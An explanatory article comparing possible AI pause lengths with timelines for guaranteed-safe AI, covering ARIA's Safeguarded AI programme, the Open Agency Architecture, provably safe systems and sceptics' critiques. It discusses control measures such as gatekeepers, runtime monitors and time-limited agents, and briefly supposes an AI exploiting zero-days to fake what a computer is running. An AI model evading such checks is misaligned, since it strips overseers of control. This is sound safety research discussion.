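# How long an AI pause could last, and how long formal safety guarantees would take to build

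## The two durations and the terms needed to compare them

Researchers who worry about very capable AI have proposed two remedies. One is an agreement to slow or stop the training of more capable systems so that work on safety can catch up. The other is to prove mathematically, against a model of the surroundings in which an AI system acts, that its actions stay within set limits. Judging whether a slowdown by companies or states would last long enough for researchers to build these proofs requires an estimate of how long each would take. Those estimates depend on how the terms are defined, because a "pause" can mean six months or several decades, and a "guarantee" can cover a firewall or everything that a superhuman machine might do.

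### Pause, slowdown and halt

A pause is an agreed stop to training more capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. The word is also a general term for pauses, slowdowns and halts. The simplest example is the six-month stop that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked of AI companies in a 2023 open letter. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the debate that followed, lists this "simple pause" first among five types of opinion.

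A slowdown is continued development at an agreed, reduced pace, usually under a capability ceiling that the parties raise in steps. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, describes a slowdown in which the American and Chinese governments intervene and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

A halt has no end date, and the parties lift it only when a stated condition holds, such as scientific consensus on safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades", until adequate safeguards exist. A halt can also end in stages. *What's in a Pause?*, an essay from the 2023 debate, describes an indefinite but not permanent moratorium in which regulators relax the rules for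 each type of system once experts agree it is safe enough.

Some AI work would continue under all of these arrangements. Under the moratorium in *What's in a Pause?*, existing systems stay in use, academics keep studying current models, and safety research continues as long as it does not involve building dangerous systems. Developers may even build new systems if they can show that the risk is low. A fixed-term pause could allow the same activities. A slowdown allows more, because training continues below the ceiling. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* describes a treaty under which research on aligning and controlling AI still advances, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about the scenario, describes economic growth "roughly doubling every year" during that time.

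The exact terms of a pause matter for research on proofs. Researchers can use existing AI models to search for proofs under any of the three arrangements. But some designs also retrain a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to make its behaviour easier to verify. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), includes this retraining as one of three main components. A limit on large new training runs would probably allow this work, while a ban on all further training of frontier models would stop it.

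### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped several older research agendas under one name and gave them a common definition. It starts from the weakness of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only on the same kind of road and in the same kind of traffic. If other drivers get used to the car and start cutting in front of it, the figure may no longer hold. Every test result depends on some assumption of this kind, and the paper calls for developers to write these assumptions down and reason from them.

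A guaranteed-safe AI system, on their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which rests on three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm.
- The verifier is the procedure that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and that gives a proof certificate which others can check.

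In the formal version, π is the AI's rule for choosing actions and m is the world model. For each state of the world and each action, m gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of π and m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. The model gives a set of distributions rather than a single one because the modeller can sometimes assign probabilities to the possibilities (Bayesian uncertainty) but sometimes knows only what is possible (Knightian uncertainty).

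Under the definition, the specification should also express society's tolerance for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model need not describe the whole world, but it should include every future effect that bears on the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues also grade the strength of verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, strong guarantees start at level 8, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9.

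The AI can remain a black box, since the guarantee applies to what the verifier has checked. This allows the use of a gatekeeper, a system that lets another AI's action through only if the action has passed verification. Dalrymple envisages the gatekeeper as an AI too, with frontier models finding the proofs. Nobody has to trust those models, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a checker.

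### A tank with a drain

A tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 3 litres of water flow in each minute, and the drain removes 5 litres a minute when open. A controller checks the level once a minute. If the level is 90 litres or more, the controller opens the drain for the next minute; otherwise the drain stays shut.

The figures for the tank, inflow and drain make up the world model. The inflow has Knightian uncertainty, meaning that we know its range but not the probabilities within it, so a proof has to hold for every inflow in that range. The specification requires the level to stay below 93 litres, which also rules out an overflow. The proof is by induction. Suppose the level is below 93 litres at some check. There are two cases.

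- If the level is below 90, the drain stays shut. At most 3 litres come in, so the level a minute later is still below 93.
- If the level is at least 90 but below 93, the drain opens. Five litres leave and at most 3 come in, so the level falls by at least 2 and ends below 91.

Either way, the level is below 93 at the next check, and with steady flows it does not reach 93 in between. A tank that starts below 93 therefore stays below 93 at every later check, which no trial run could prove, however long it lasted.

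A learned AI could replace the fixed rule and decide for itself when to drain, perhaps by forecasting the inflow. A gatekeeper can run the same reasoning every minute. It lets the AI open the drain at any time, but lets it keep the drain shut only below 90 litres. The AI is therefore free to choose whenever its choice cannot break the specification. The gatekeeper would also let the AI leave the drain open permanently and empty the tank, because the specification doesn't require the tank to hold any water.

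Then a rag blocks the drain. With the level at 92 and the inflow at its maximum, the next three readings are 95, 98 and 101, and the tank overflows in the third minute. The proof is still correct, but it showed that the level stays below 93 *if* an open drain removes 5 litres a minute. That condition no longer holds, so the guarantee is void. By the definition's own standard, the world model was deficient from the start because it left out blocked drains, which plainly bear on the specification. Finding that flaw required someone who knew about drains, because the verifier had no means of detecting it.

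An engineer might repair the model by letting an open drain remove anything from 0 to 5 litres. The old rule then fails verification because the level can rise from 92 to 95, 98 and then 101, so the tank needs a second drain or a valve on the inlet. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another defence, which is to monitor the running system for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a trustworthy backup ready to take over. In the tank, an open drain should lower the level by at least 2 litres in a minute. If the level does not fall, the monitor can shut the inlet while the level is still below 96.

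They also quantify how much an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per minute, this lower bound is about 99.86 per cent over a day and about 59 per cent over a year. One remedy is to clear a system for a limited period and verify it again before the next.

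### Three grades of result

One paragraph was enough to model the tank. Real systems differ enormously in how much of the world the model has to contain, so asking how long "formal guarantees" will take makes little sense without saying for which system.

A **verified component** is a bounded piece of software or hardware, such as a firewall or an operating-system kernel, with a proof that it meets its specification. One example, from Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (the revised May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme), is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. It withstood sustained attack by expert testers in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The programme tried its methods on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple and colleagues expect other quick successes of this size, including tamper-proof sensors and chips that work only in permitted places, and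 they think these may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not.

A **domain gatekeeper** approves an AI's actions in one modelled field of use. ARIA's *Funded projects* names energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as intended fields. Balancing a power grid is like controlling the tank on a vast scale. The physics is familiar and operators can measure most of what matters, but a grid has a great many interacting parts, including the people who use electricity.

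A **general gatekeeper** would clear the actions of a highly capable general AI in the open world, where an action might be a piece of advice, a molecule or a business plan. The specification is as hard to write as the model, since it has to define harm for every kind of action. The model must also allow for human behaviour, which nobody can predict in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle people much as the tank example handles inflow, with a set of possible behaviours for each person and a proof that covers them all. The wider the set, the fewer useful actions the gatekeeper can clear. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which set out the thinking behind ARIA's programme, conceded that formally verifying fully general AI "may be impossible" but thought certifiable solutions to particular ambitious tasks were likely. He still believed that people would eventually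 build auditable models of everything physical and social on which human flourishing depends, though others doubt that such models can exist.

Verified components make the systems around an AI harder to attack, and a domain gatekeeper makes one use of AI safer, but neither would show that developers could safely resume training ever more capable general systems. A general gatekeeper might. Estimates of how long one grade would take to build should therefore not be used for another.

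### Calendar time and research effort

A pause is measured in calendar time, whereas technical work is often estimated in effort, the amount of labour a task takes. Ammann cites an AI model that rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks of labour. How much calendar time such automation would save on a whole project depends on what else the project has to wait for.

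Suppose that a controller for a regional power grid needs 60 person-months of modelling and proof, after which the operator watches it for a year, through all four seasons, before handing over control. With a team of five, the project takes 24 months. If AI cuts the labour to a tenth, the same team finishes in a little over 13 months. Labour falls by 90 per cent, but elapsed time falls by only 45 per cent because the year of watching is no shorter. Several tasks in Dalrymple's 2024 plan similarly limit how much time AI can save: human teams audit the world models, the people a system affects deliberate over acceptable risk, and software builders take their requirements from theorists who are still working out the theory. AI can help with each of these, but people still have to read, argue and decide.

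The effort one project took is also a poor guide to how much another will take. Ammann notes that the labour of proof has historically scaled badly with the size of the system, so nobody can estimate the time needed for a national grid by multiplying up the years spent on one small kernel. She expects AI to change how that labour scales.

A pause's starting date matters as much as its length. If a domain gatekeeper will be ready in 2034, a two-year pause that begins in 2033 will last long enough, but a five-year pause that begins in 2027 will end too early. The pause only needs to be long enough for the work that remains when it begins.

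A funding programme's closing date need not match the time its research will take. ARIA's programme ends at the close of 2027, and ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why it has already changed direction once. Ammann defines success by that date as "credible proof points", meaning demonstrations on consequential systems and the tools behind them, and she expects others to build the most important applications afterwards. The 2024 plan also aimed only for a proof of concept, in at least one narrow domain. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, supposed that after a successful programme it would take 10 to 13 years of research to reach the point where humanity could safely release superhuman AI agents. He took the general perception at the time to be 30 years. He chose these figures for a simplified model of whether rival powers would cooperate, so they are weak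 evidence as forecasts, but they do show that he expected most of the work to come after the programme closed.

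## The view that formal guarantees can be built within a few years

Researchers who expect formal guarantees soon also expect that AI models will before long do most of the modelling and proving that has so far taken specialists years. David Dalrymple based a plan on this expectation, the Open Agency Architecture, which he proposed in December 2022, before he joined ARIA. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, describes the plan in detail ("davidad" is Dalrymple's online name). Dalrymple proofread the text and wrote much of the annex, which contains a roadmap with dates.

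### The Open Agency Architecture

The plan is to build an AI system that would help end what Dalrymple calls the acute risk period, the years in which a badly designed or misused AI could cause a catastrophe.

The work would begin with a world model. Language models close to human level would read some two million scientific papers, only a handful of them crucial, and turn the findings into a formal description that human experts would check line by line. This world model would cover many scales but use fine detail only where it matters. If a robot worked in a room where a chemistry experiment was running, the world model would have to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion; otherwise it could leave out the molecules. Where scientists disagree, it would include several theories. Other language models would help people state, in the same formal language, what the AI must never do.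 These language models would then search for situations in which every stated condition holds but people would still be unhappy.

Next, developers train an AI inside the world model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) and try to prove limits on what it will do there. Since the world model is really a set M of rival models, Dalrymple judges a strategy π by its worst case. If U is a score for how well the stated conditions hold, the value of π is

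min over m in M of E_m[U(π)],

the lowest expected score that any model in the set gives it. Nobody has to decide how probable each theory is, but the method cannot guard against a possibility that nobody put into the set.

If several strategies pass, a bargaining procedure chooses among them on behalf of the people affected. Testers then attack the chosen strategy and inspect its inner workings, as they would with any other AI. The AI acts in the world only after these tests, by training and supervising narrow agents for particular jobs. Every part has a time limit, perhaps a week for the overall strategy and a minute for a narrow agent. The reward turns negative after the limit, which gives the AI a reason to stop, and people can then repeat the process.

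This is close in grade to a general gatekeeper, because the world model has to cover whatever an influential AI might affect. Dalrymple's optimism depends on four hypotheses.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people can build a world model precise enough that behaviour proved safe in the model would be safe in reality, and computationally light enough to train an AI in. The model could leave out physics more fundamental than quantum chemistry, because an AI that had passed the proof stage would stay away from risky physics experiments. Dalrymple agreed that building the model would still be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but he believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One reviewer found this comparison very implausible. Even if Dalrymple is right about the cost, that would not establish how many years the project would take.

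Kolly and Segerie think extracting a world model from the scientific literature is only a bit harder than writing Microsoft Flight Simulator or The Sims. Programmers have already built those games, they point out, and AI models will at some point write such programs quickly. But a proof needs a model whose errors have known limits, which a game can do without as long as it convinces its players.

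The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a fairly coarse list of prohibitions would keep people safe. In Dalrymple's example, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. He claimed only that such a list would be enough for a few weeks of operation, until a better solution arrives. Many of the prohibitions would protect boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. These rules could guard against deaths from violence or pandemics, but they would probably stop the AI from curing cancer, because cancer occurs inside the boundary.

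The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that computers can prove the required limits at this scale. Kolly and Segerie point out that verification tools could handle neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, the tools worked only in simple environments, and Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether a few years would be enough to change that. The remaining hypothesis is that developers can train AIs to respect time limits.

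Kolly and Segerie thought the plan would require the major AI companies to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing. The pause could not come early, because only models close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human ability across most tasks) could write the world model. They wrote that the plan was impossible with the AI of 2023. Their one-year minimum covers only the time to carry out the method and excludes the research needed to invent it.

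### A roadmap that ends where construction begins

The roadmap in the annex shows what would happen if everything went as fast as possible.

| Stage | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third quarter of 2023 | Early research, including toy versions of the method |
| 2 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies |
| 3 | Late 2024 or 2025, and 2028 at the latest | A formal arrangement by which companies increase their investment |
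| 4 | By 2029 | An international consortium to build the architecture |

The consortium's task is to build the architecture, so construction would be starting in 2029. The roadmap has no date for a finished system. Dalrymple chose 2029 for a political reason. He wanted the project to start early enough that people who favour rapid AI progress would not experience it as a slowdown.

One of the two authors later compared events with the roadmap and found that political progress was ahead of technical progress. With ARIA's funding and a position paper with well-known co-authors, the project had almost reached stage 3, but most of the stage 1 experiments had not happened. One of the missing experiments was a toy version in a video game like Super Mario. The author argued that someone should have built it by now if it was simple, and that people ought to know if it wasn't. Mainly because of the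 lack of prototypes, the author did not recommend such approaches more widely to policymakers. The author also thought that the full plan would probably not happen in time.

In May 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, proposed a smaller starting point. They divided a minimal version into nine projects, beginning with decisions that institutions already make. For example, if a city lets its residents share out a budget b among a finite set X of proposals, the permitted decisions are the functions f from X to the non-negative numbers whose values add up to at most b. Language models would be trained to turn plain descriptions into formulas of this kind. In the simplest version, a council of experts would replace the world model by writing down what they expect to happen. This could help divide research funds or energy supplies, but in this form it would prove nothing about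 how an AI behaves.

Turan and colleagues gave no dates, but they expected the full architecture to slow AI development. They welcomed this if all the major companies committed to it, since safety work would then have more time. If only some did, the others might continue with a riskier approach.

### Theorem proving as the way to safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that AI will soon be able to supply the many proofs that both Dalrymple's plan and their own related proposal need. They reason that no AI, however capable, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so people can build hardware that acts only when it receives a valid proof of safety. In one of their examples, terrorists want an AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof,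 so the plot would fail at every stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro were optimistic about timing because they treated proof as a search problem. The number of possible strings of symbols grows exponentially with the length of a proof, but anyone can check a proposed proof quickly. AI had already mastered searches of this kind in chess and Go. Splitting a problem also makes the search much smaller. If every step offers two choices, a proof of 40 steps has 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. If a language model can suggest a halfway point, two searches of 20 steps have 2 × 2²⁰ candidates in total, about two million. They also noted that AI systems proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. They suspected that theorem proving was about to change as other fields of AI had when machine learning arrived, but gave no date more specific than "soon".

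Tegmark and Omohundro list finding proofs as one of four tasks, along with discovering a good algorithm, writing the specification and producing code that meets it. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and they advise starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials. A rule against driving humanity extinct is much harder to formalise, and they leave it for later.

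They also differ from Dalrymple about what the proof should cover. His gatekeeper can treat an AI as a black box and check its actions, whereas they expect that powerful deployed systems will generally be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. AI would produce this code by extracting what a network has learned. A network might do this for itself, but perhaps only once it had reached AGI, which some researchers would consider too late. Otherwise another AI would have to do it, so the timetable also depends on progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside.

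Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AGI. Their argument uses Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable AI may find that way. This is a reason to want proofs, but it is not evidence of how soon they will come. A proof can exist and still be too long for any computer to find. It also covers the system only as someone has described it. If the description of a tank assumes a clear drain, for example, a proof that the tank won't overflow doesn't apply once the drain is blocked.

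Several of the research problems that Tegmark and Omohundro pose concern the physical world. Engineers would need precise models, with known error bounds, of locks, motors and DNA synthesisers. They would also need sensors that nobody can fool and proof that a device will detect every physically possible form of tampering. Better theorem provers would solve only part of these problems. The early targets are verified components. One is a chip that runs only certified programs, which bears directly on a pause because whoever controlled the certificates could limit how fast frontier AI advances.

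### ARIA's plan of 2024

ARIA put £59 million into developing these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Outside the programme, it funds 15 smaller projects on related mathematics with up to £500,000 each. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a gatekeeper that keeps AI agents within agreed limits "for a given application", such as balancing an electricity grid. Such a domain gatekeeper requires a model of far less of the world than the Open Agency Architecture did.

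In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple organised the work around three claims by sceptics. The first was that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, and he planned to respond with a modelling tool that experts could use without being mathematicians. The second was that provably safe AI could not compete economically, so he planned a simulation in which an AI with proven limits ran a complex system better than uncertified rivals. The third was that no one would use such systems, and he planned to respond with an organisation that ran one in production.

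A specification in his plan could be quite exact. In one example, the verifier has to show that the AI has less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This excludes accidents that would have happened anyway.

Dalrymple could hope for results within one programme because he looked for fields with settled science, adequate measurements and outcomes that do not depend too heavily on tiny differences in starting conditions. Ideally, the only difficulty would be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Each field also needed an existing method to beat, and full deployment there had to be worth billions of pounds. These conditions exclude much of what a general gatekeeper would have to handle, above all human behaviour.

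Some of the preparation was slow work done by people. According to ARIA, one team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the industry's processes before testing with industrial partners. ARIA also funded six teams from economics, law, philosophy and related fields to work on how societies should set the specifications.

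The 2024 plan contains a longer period as well. Dalrymple hoped to convince the world that guaranteed-safe systems could make it safe to release superhuman AI agents in less than 15 years. This figure is a condition for cooperation, and his game-theoretic model shows where it comes from. Two players each choose between a safe route and mainstream AI development. On the safe route, they use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees for T years, and in those years they earn only a fraction α₀ of what unrestricted AI would bring. If γ is the yearly discount factor, the share of the total value that they keep is

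α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

With a discount rate of 5.33 per cent, T at 10 years and α₀ at 16.9 per cent, α is about 66 per cent. Dalrymple also assumed a 50 per cent chance of disaster on the mainstream route and 0.6 per cent on the safe one. If the other player takes the safe route, a player can expect 0.66 from doing the same and 0.51 from defecting, so both have reason to cooperate. If the other player defects, a player can expect 0.28 from defecting and 0.08 from taking the safe route, so each side has to trust the other.

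A longer wait lowers α, which reduces the reward for patience. With α₀ at 5 per cent, the minimum in the plan, the same formulas make defection the better choice once T passes about 14 years. The 15-year limit is therefore an estimate of how long rivals would be willing to wait, not of how fast researchers can work, and it depends on assumptions that Dalrymple picked.

He expected that by the end of the wait, guaranteed-safe systems would have made society robust enough against rogue AI for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He still did not expect a general gatekeeper by then. Making society this robust would be another way to make it safe to resume, and it depends on the strength of society's defences as much as on proofs about any one AI.

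### The change of direction in November 2025

Little more than a year into the programme, AI progress overtook one of its main parts, the machine-learning work. A single institution would have adapted frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that a verifier could approve. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said he had stopped the selection of a team shortly before applications closed. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought AI companies would soon supply many of the needed abilities by default. He would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to the toolkit for modelling and proof.

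The decision is evidence for part of the optimists' case, because a funder with money at stake judged that general AI progress would produce much of the proving ability without its help. But Dalrymple also concluded from this progress that if AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and that work on software would produce results faster than work on physical systems.

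His leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Such a firewall is a verified component, a grade below the domain gatekeeper that the 2024 plan had promised. Faster AI had made the proofs easier to get but had also led the programme to start with this more modest kind of result.

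Dalrymple expected the toolkit to improve AI in turn. Companies want hard tasks to train their models on, and a proof checker is more difficult to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to hold in every case. Models trained with the tools would then be better at using them.

### What ARIA promises by the end of 2027

The May 2026 plan also changes the programme's aim, which was originally to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and has redirected the programme towards making society more resilient. This weakens the 2024 plan, which relied on rivals agreeing that the safe route was worth a wait of 10 years or more.

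Ammann sets these aims for the programme:

- a common formal language for models that mix software, physics and chance, with exact definitions and rules for combining models;
- open-source infrastructure in which large numbers of AI agents write, store and check proofs in parallel;
- tools that help people to write and audit specifications, and that warn them when a running system departs from its model;
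- research on how the people affected should settle acceptable risks, and how one organisation can trust another's proofs;
- verified products in real fields of use, beginning with cybersecurity.

She compares the most ambitious form of the language to the relational model of 1970, the basis of the modern database industry. The infrastructure would join a database to a proof checker, so that nobody could store a theorem without a valid proof. Others can build on these foundations, whose value by 2027 will depend on how well the demonstrations go.

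Ammann accepts that an ordinary proof may be out of reach for a neural network that runs a power grid. She proposes using certificates instead, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The tank in the earlier example has a simple certificate. Whenever the level is above 90 litres, the open drain lowers it by at least 2 litres a minute, so the level must return to 90 within a predictable time. Engineers call a quantity that keeps falling in this way a Lyapunov function. Nobody could write one by hand for a large grid, but an AI might learn a candidate, and a small trusted program could then confirm that it works.

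Cybersecurity is the best supported of the promises. After DARPA's tests of seL4, ARIA mainly has to show that AI makes the method faster and extends it to larger systems. Ammann gives no dates for energy, transport, telecommunications and medical devices. She wants to move into these fields as the tools mature, and considers it hard to forecast how far the tools will reach. In May 2026 the toolkit was fully funded, but part of the money for applications was still unallocated. She was considering another call for applications in 2027, which would leave the new teams at most a year before the programme closed.

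After that, Ammann leaves the main applications to others, who will also have to maintain the toolkit, write its documentation and agree on standards. Companies and their partners will have to bring verified products into everyday use without weakening the guarantees. She also notes that the value of AI assistance depends on how reliable and well aligned the models remain, and lists as an open question whether to assume that they will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

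### The dates by grade of result

In a later edition of the 2024 plan, Dalrymple wrote that ARIA concentrates on research that could open up new approaches to safety and governance in 3 to 10 years, but he didn't say which grade of result he meant. For the comprehensive world models he believes in, he gives no timeline more specific than "eventually".

| Grade | What the sources date | What they leave undated |
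|---|---|---|
| Verified component | Demonstrations that start with cybersecurity, by the end of 2027 (Ammann) | Wide use in critical systems |
| Domain gatekeeper | A proof of concept in at least one narrow field by the end of the programme (2024 plan) | Any particular field, under the 2026 plan |
| General gatekeeper | A consortium to build the Open Agency Architecture, by 2029 (Kolly and Segerie) | Completion |

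None of these sources gives a date for a general gatekeeper. The closest is Dalrymple's modelling assumption of 10 to 13 more years after the end of 2027, which gives a date between 2037 and 2040. The assumption is only that society could withstand rogue AI by then, not that anyone could verify whatever a superhuman system might do.

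## The view that complete world models would take decades or cannot be built

The main sceptics accept that AI will get better at finding proofs, but they doubt that anyone can describe enough of the world for a proof of safety to hold in it. Nora Ammann, replying to critics of guaranteed-safe AI, named two critiques from 2024 as the most substantial: an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson argues that strong guarantees against the gravest AI threats will not come in the near term. Neither he nor Hatfield-Dodds claims that formal guarantees are permanently impossible, though another author did in 2026.

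### What a proof covers

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. Dickson points out that the proof did not cover the physics of the descent or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Flawless software would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

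Dickson finds the same limit in self-driving cars. Their makers use formal methods to check the cars' internal models, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson infers that nobody can produce one. The lack of a proof is good evidence of what specialists could do by hand, but weaker evidence of what they could do with AI doing much of the labour.

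In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related point from his experience maintaining Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, and errors can enter between each one and the next. In his view, a framework with a world model still has this problem and has "just moved it around a bit", since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing the dangers and asking directly how each could arise.

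Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model. She answers that other safety methods also rest on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model lets other people inspect those assumptions. This makes errors such as leaving the blocked drain out of the tank model easier to find, but the proof doesn't show that none remain.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring a running system for surprises, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. This is mostly an objection to the word "guarantee". A conditional guarantee can be combined with an alarm for when its condition fails, as it was in the tank. One researcher who works on the approach conceded that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the approach supplies only some of several layers of protection.

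Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in the proof. A hidden defect or back door would make the proof irrelevant, and someone using a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann would tie each proof to its system cryptographically, though she agrees that this works only if people can trust the hardware. Some physical inspection is therefore still necessary.

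### Biology, missing data and coarse models

The disagreement is easiest to follow for a DNA synthesis machine that must prove a sequence is harmless before making it. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the body for years. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating them for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computing, even if each were as simple as the simulated one. Hatfield-Dodds said that the demand for such a proof amounted to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", which is a figure of speech and not an estimate.

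A perfect simulator would also need data on the initial state of whatever it simulates. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at that resolution would fill 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson reports that a leading expert in the field thinks a complete map is unlikely in the next few decades.

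Steve Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. The world model would then have to describe the machine and the ways of tampering with it, but not the human body. The board would still have to judge each sequence and might judge wrongly, and every new medicine would have to wait for its approval. But the board could use ordinary evidence, and nobody would have to simulate 36 trillion cells. Dickson had some grounds for his reading, because Dalrymple and his co-authors wrote of keeping the risk from any given sequence below a set bound. Elsewhere they mention only synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, which is much closer to Omohundro's list.

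Ammann tries to make the proof cover some of the biology. She argues that to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to model every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, each in a tiny patch of cell membrane, and show that no pair lets the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, say, that would mean 150,000 small simulations instead of one enormous one. She concedes that this is too hard for present methods. The rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human DNA.

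Both replies use bounds instead of exact predictions. For example, a model can correctly imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the temperature. Logicians call a model sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies every truth about its subject. A safety proof needs a sound model, but that model can be very incomplete. Gaps in the data about starting conditions then matter less, because the model can allow for every starting state consistent with the measurements.

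Ammann's example of a useful coarse model is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could still win matches against people. Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a coarse model can be useful but not that anyone can prove it sound.

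If the bounds are too wide, however, a gatekeeper cannot clear any action, and the AI does nothing. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple (davidad) called this paralysis "the most likely failure mode" of his plan. He thought some ambitious tasks would avoid it, such as having robots install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures, and talk to people only from a highly structured script. He said such tasks might not be enough to end the period of acute risk.

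Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe that developers can find bounds that are both sound and tight enough to be useful, and called the claim "risible". He had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and his colleagues drafted their paper, and had turned down an offer of co-authorship. He would welcome a demonstration that proved him wrong.

### The reviews of the 2023 plan

These objections apply most strongly to Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, which needs the broadest world model. Several reader reviews and comments under Kolly and Segerie's account contain specific tests.

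One reviewer doubted that anyone could build a good enough model with a practical amount of computing, that verifiers could prove the required limits, and that companies would accept the expense. The reviewer proposed a robot factory as a test case and found it "quite implausible" that people could build and run one that was provably safe by this method. The reviewer thought running a factory was about the least that AI would have to do to be useful. The reviewer gave no calculation to support this opinion, but a provably safe factory would change the reviewer's mind.

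Another commenter considered a much smaller goal, a screen that reliably shows which program a computer is running. An AI could falsify the display by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. If the world model has to contain every such flaw, somebody must verify the whole computer, and the commenter doubted Dalrymple's belief that the project could cost less than the Large Hadron Collider in that case. Someone suggested in reply that the model could reject any action it could not show to be harmless. The commenter agreed that judging one action is easier than proving a computer free of flaws, but guessed that no competitive method was in sight even for the easier task.

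Kolly and Segerie had written that the model needs only quantum chemistry and the levels above it. A commenter with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry objected that simulations cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor, and that simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days. A cubic metre contains 10²⁷ such cubes. The plan would avoid such detail in most places, but not where the AI proposes a new material or molecule. A later comment in the thread proposed that people carry out experiments on new materials and molecules themselves, under tight security, which would keep the plan viable because the proof would no longer have to cover this part of the work.

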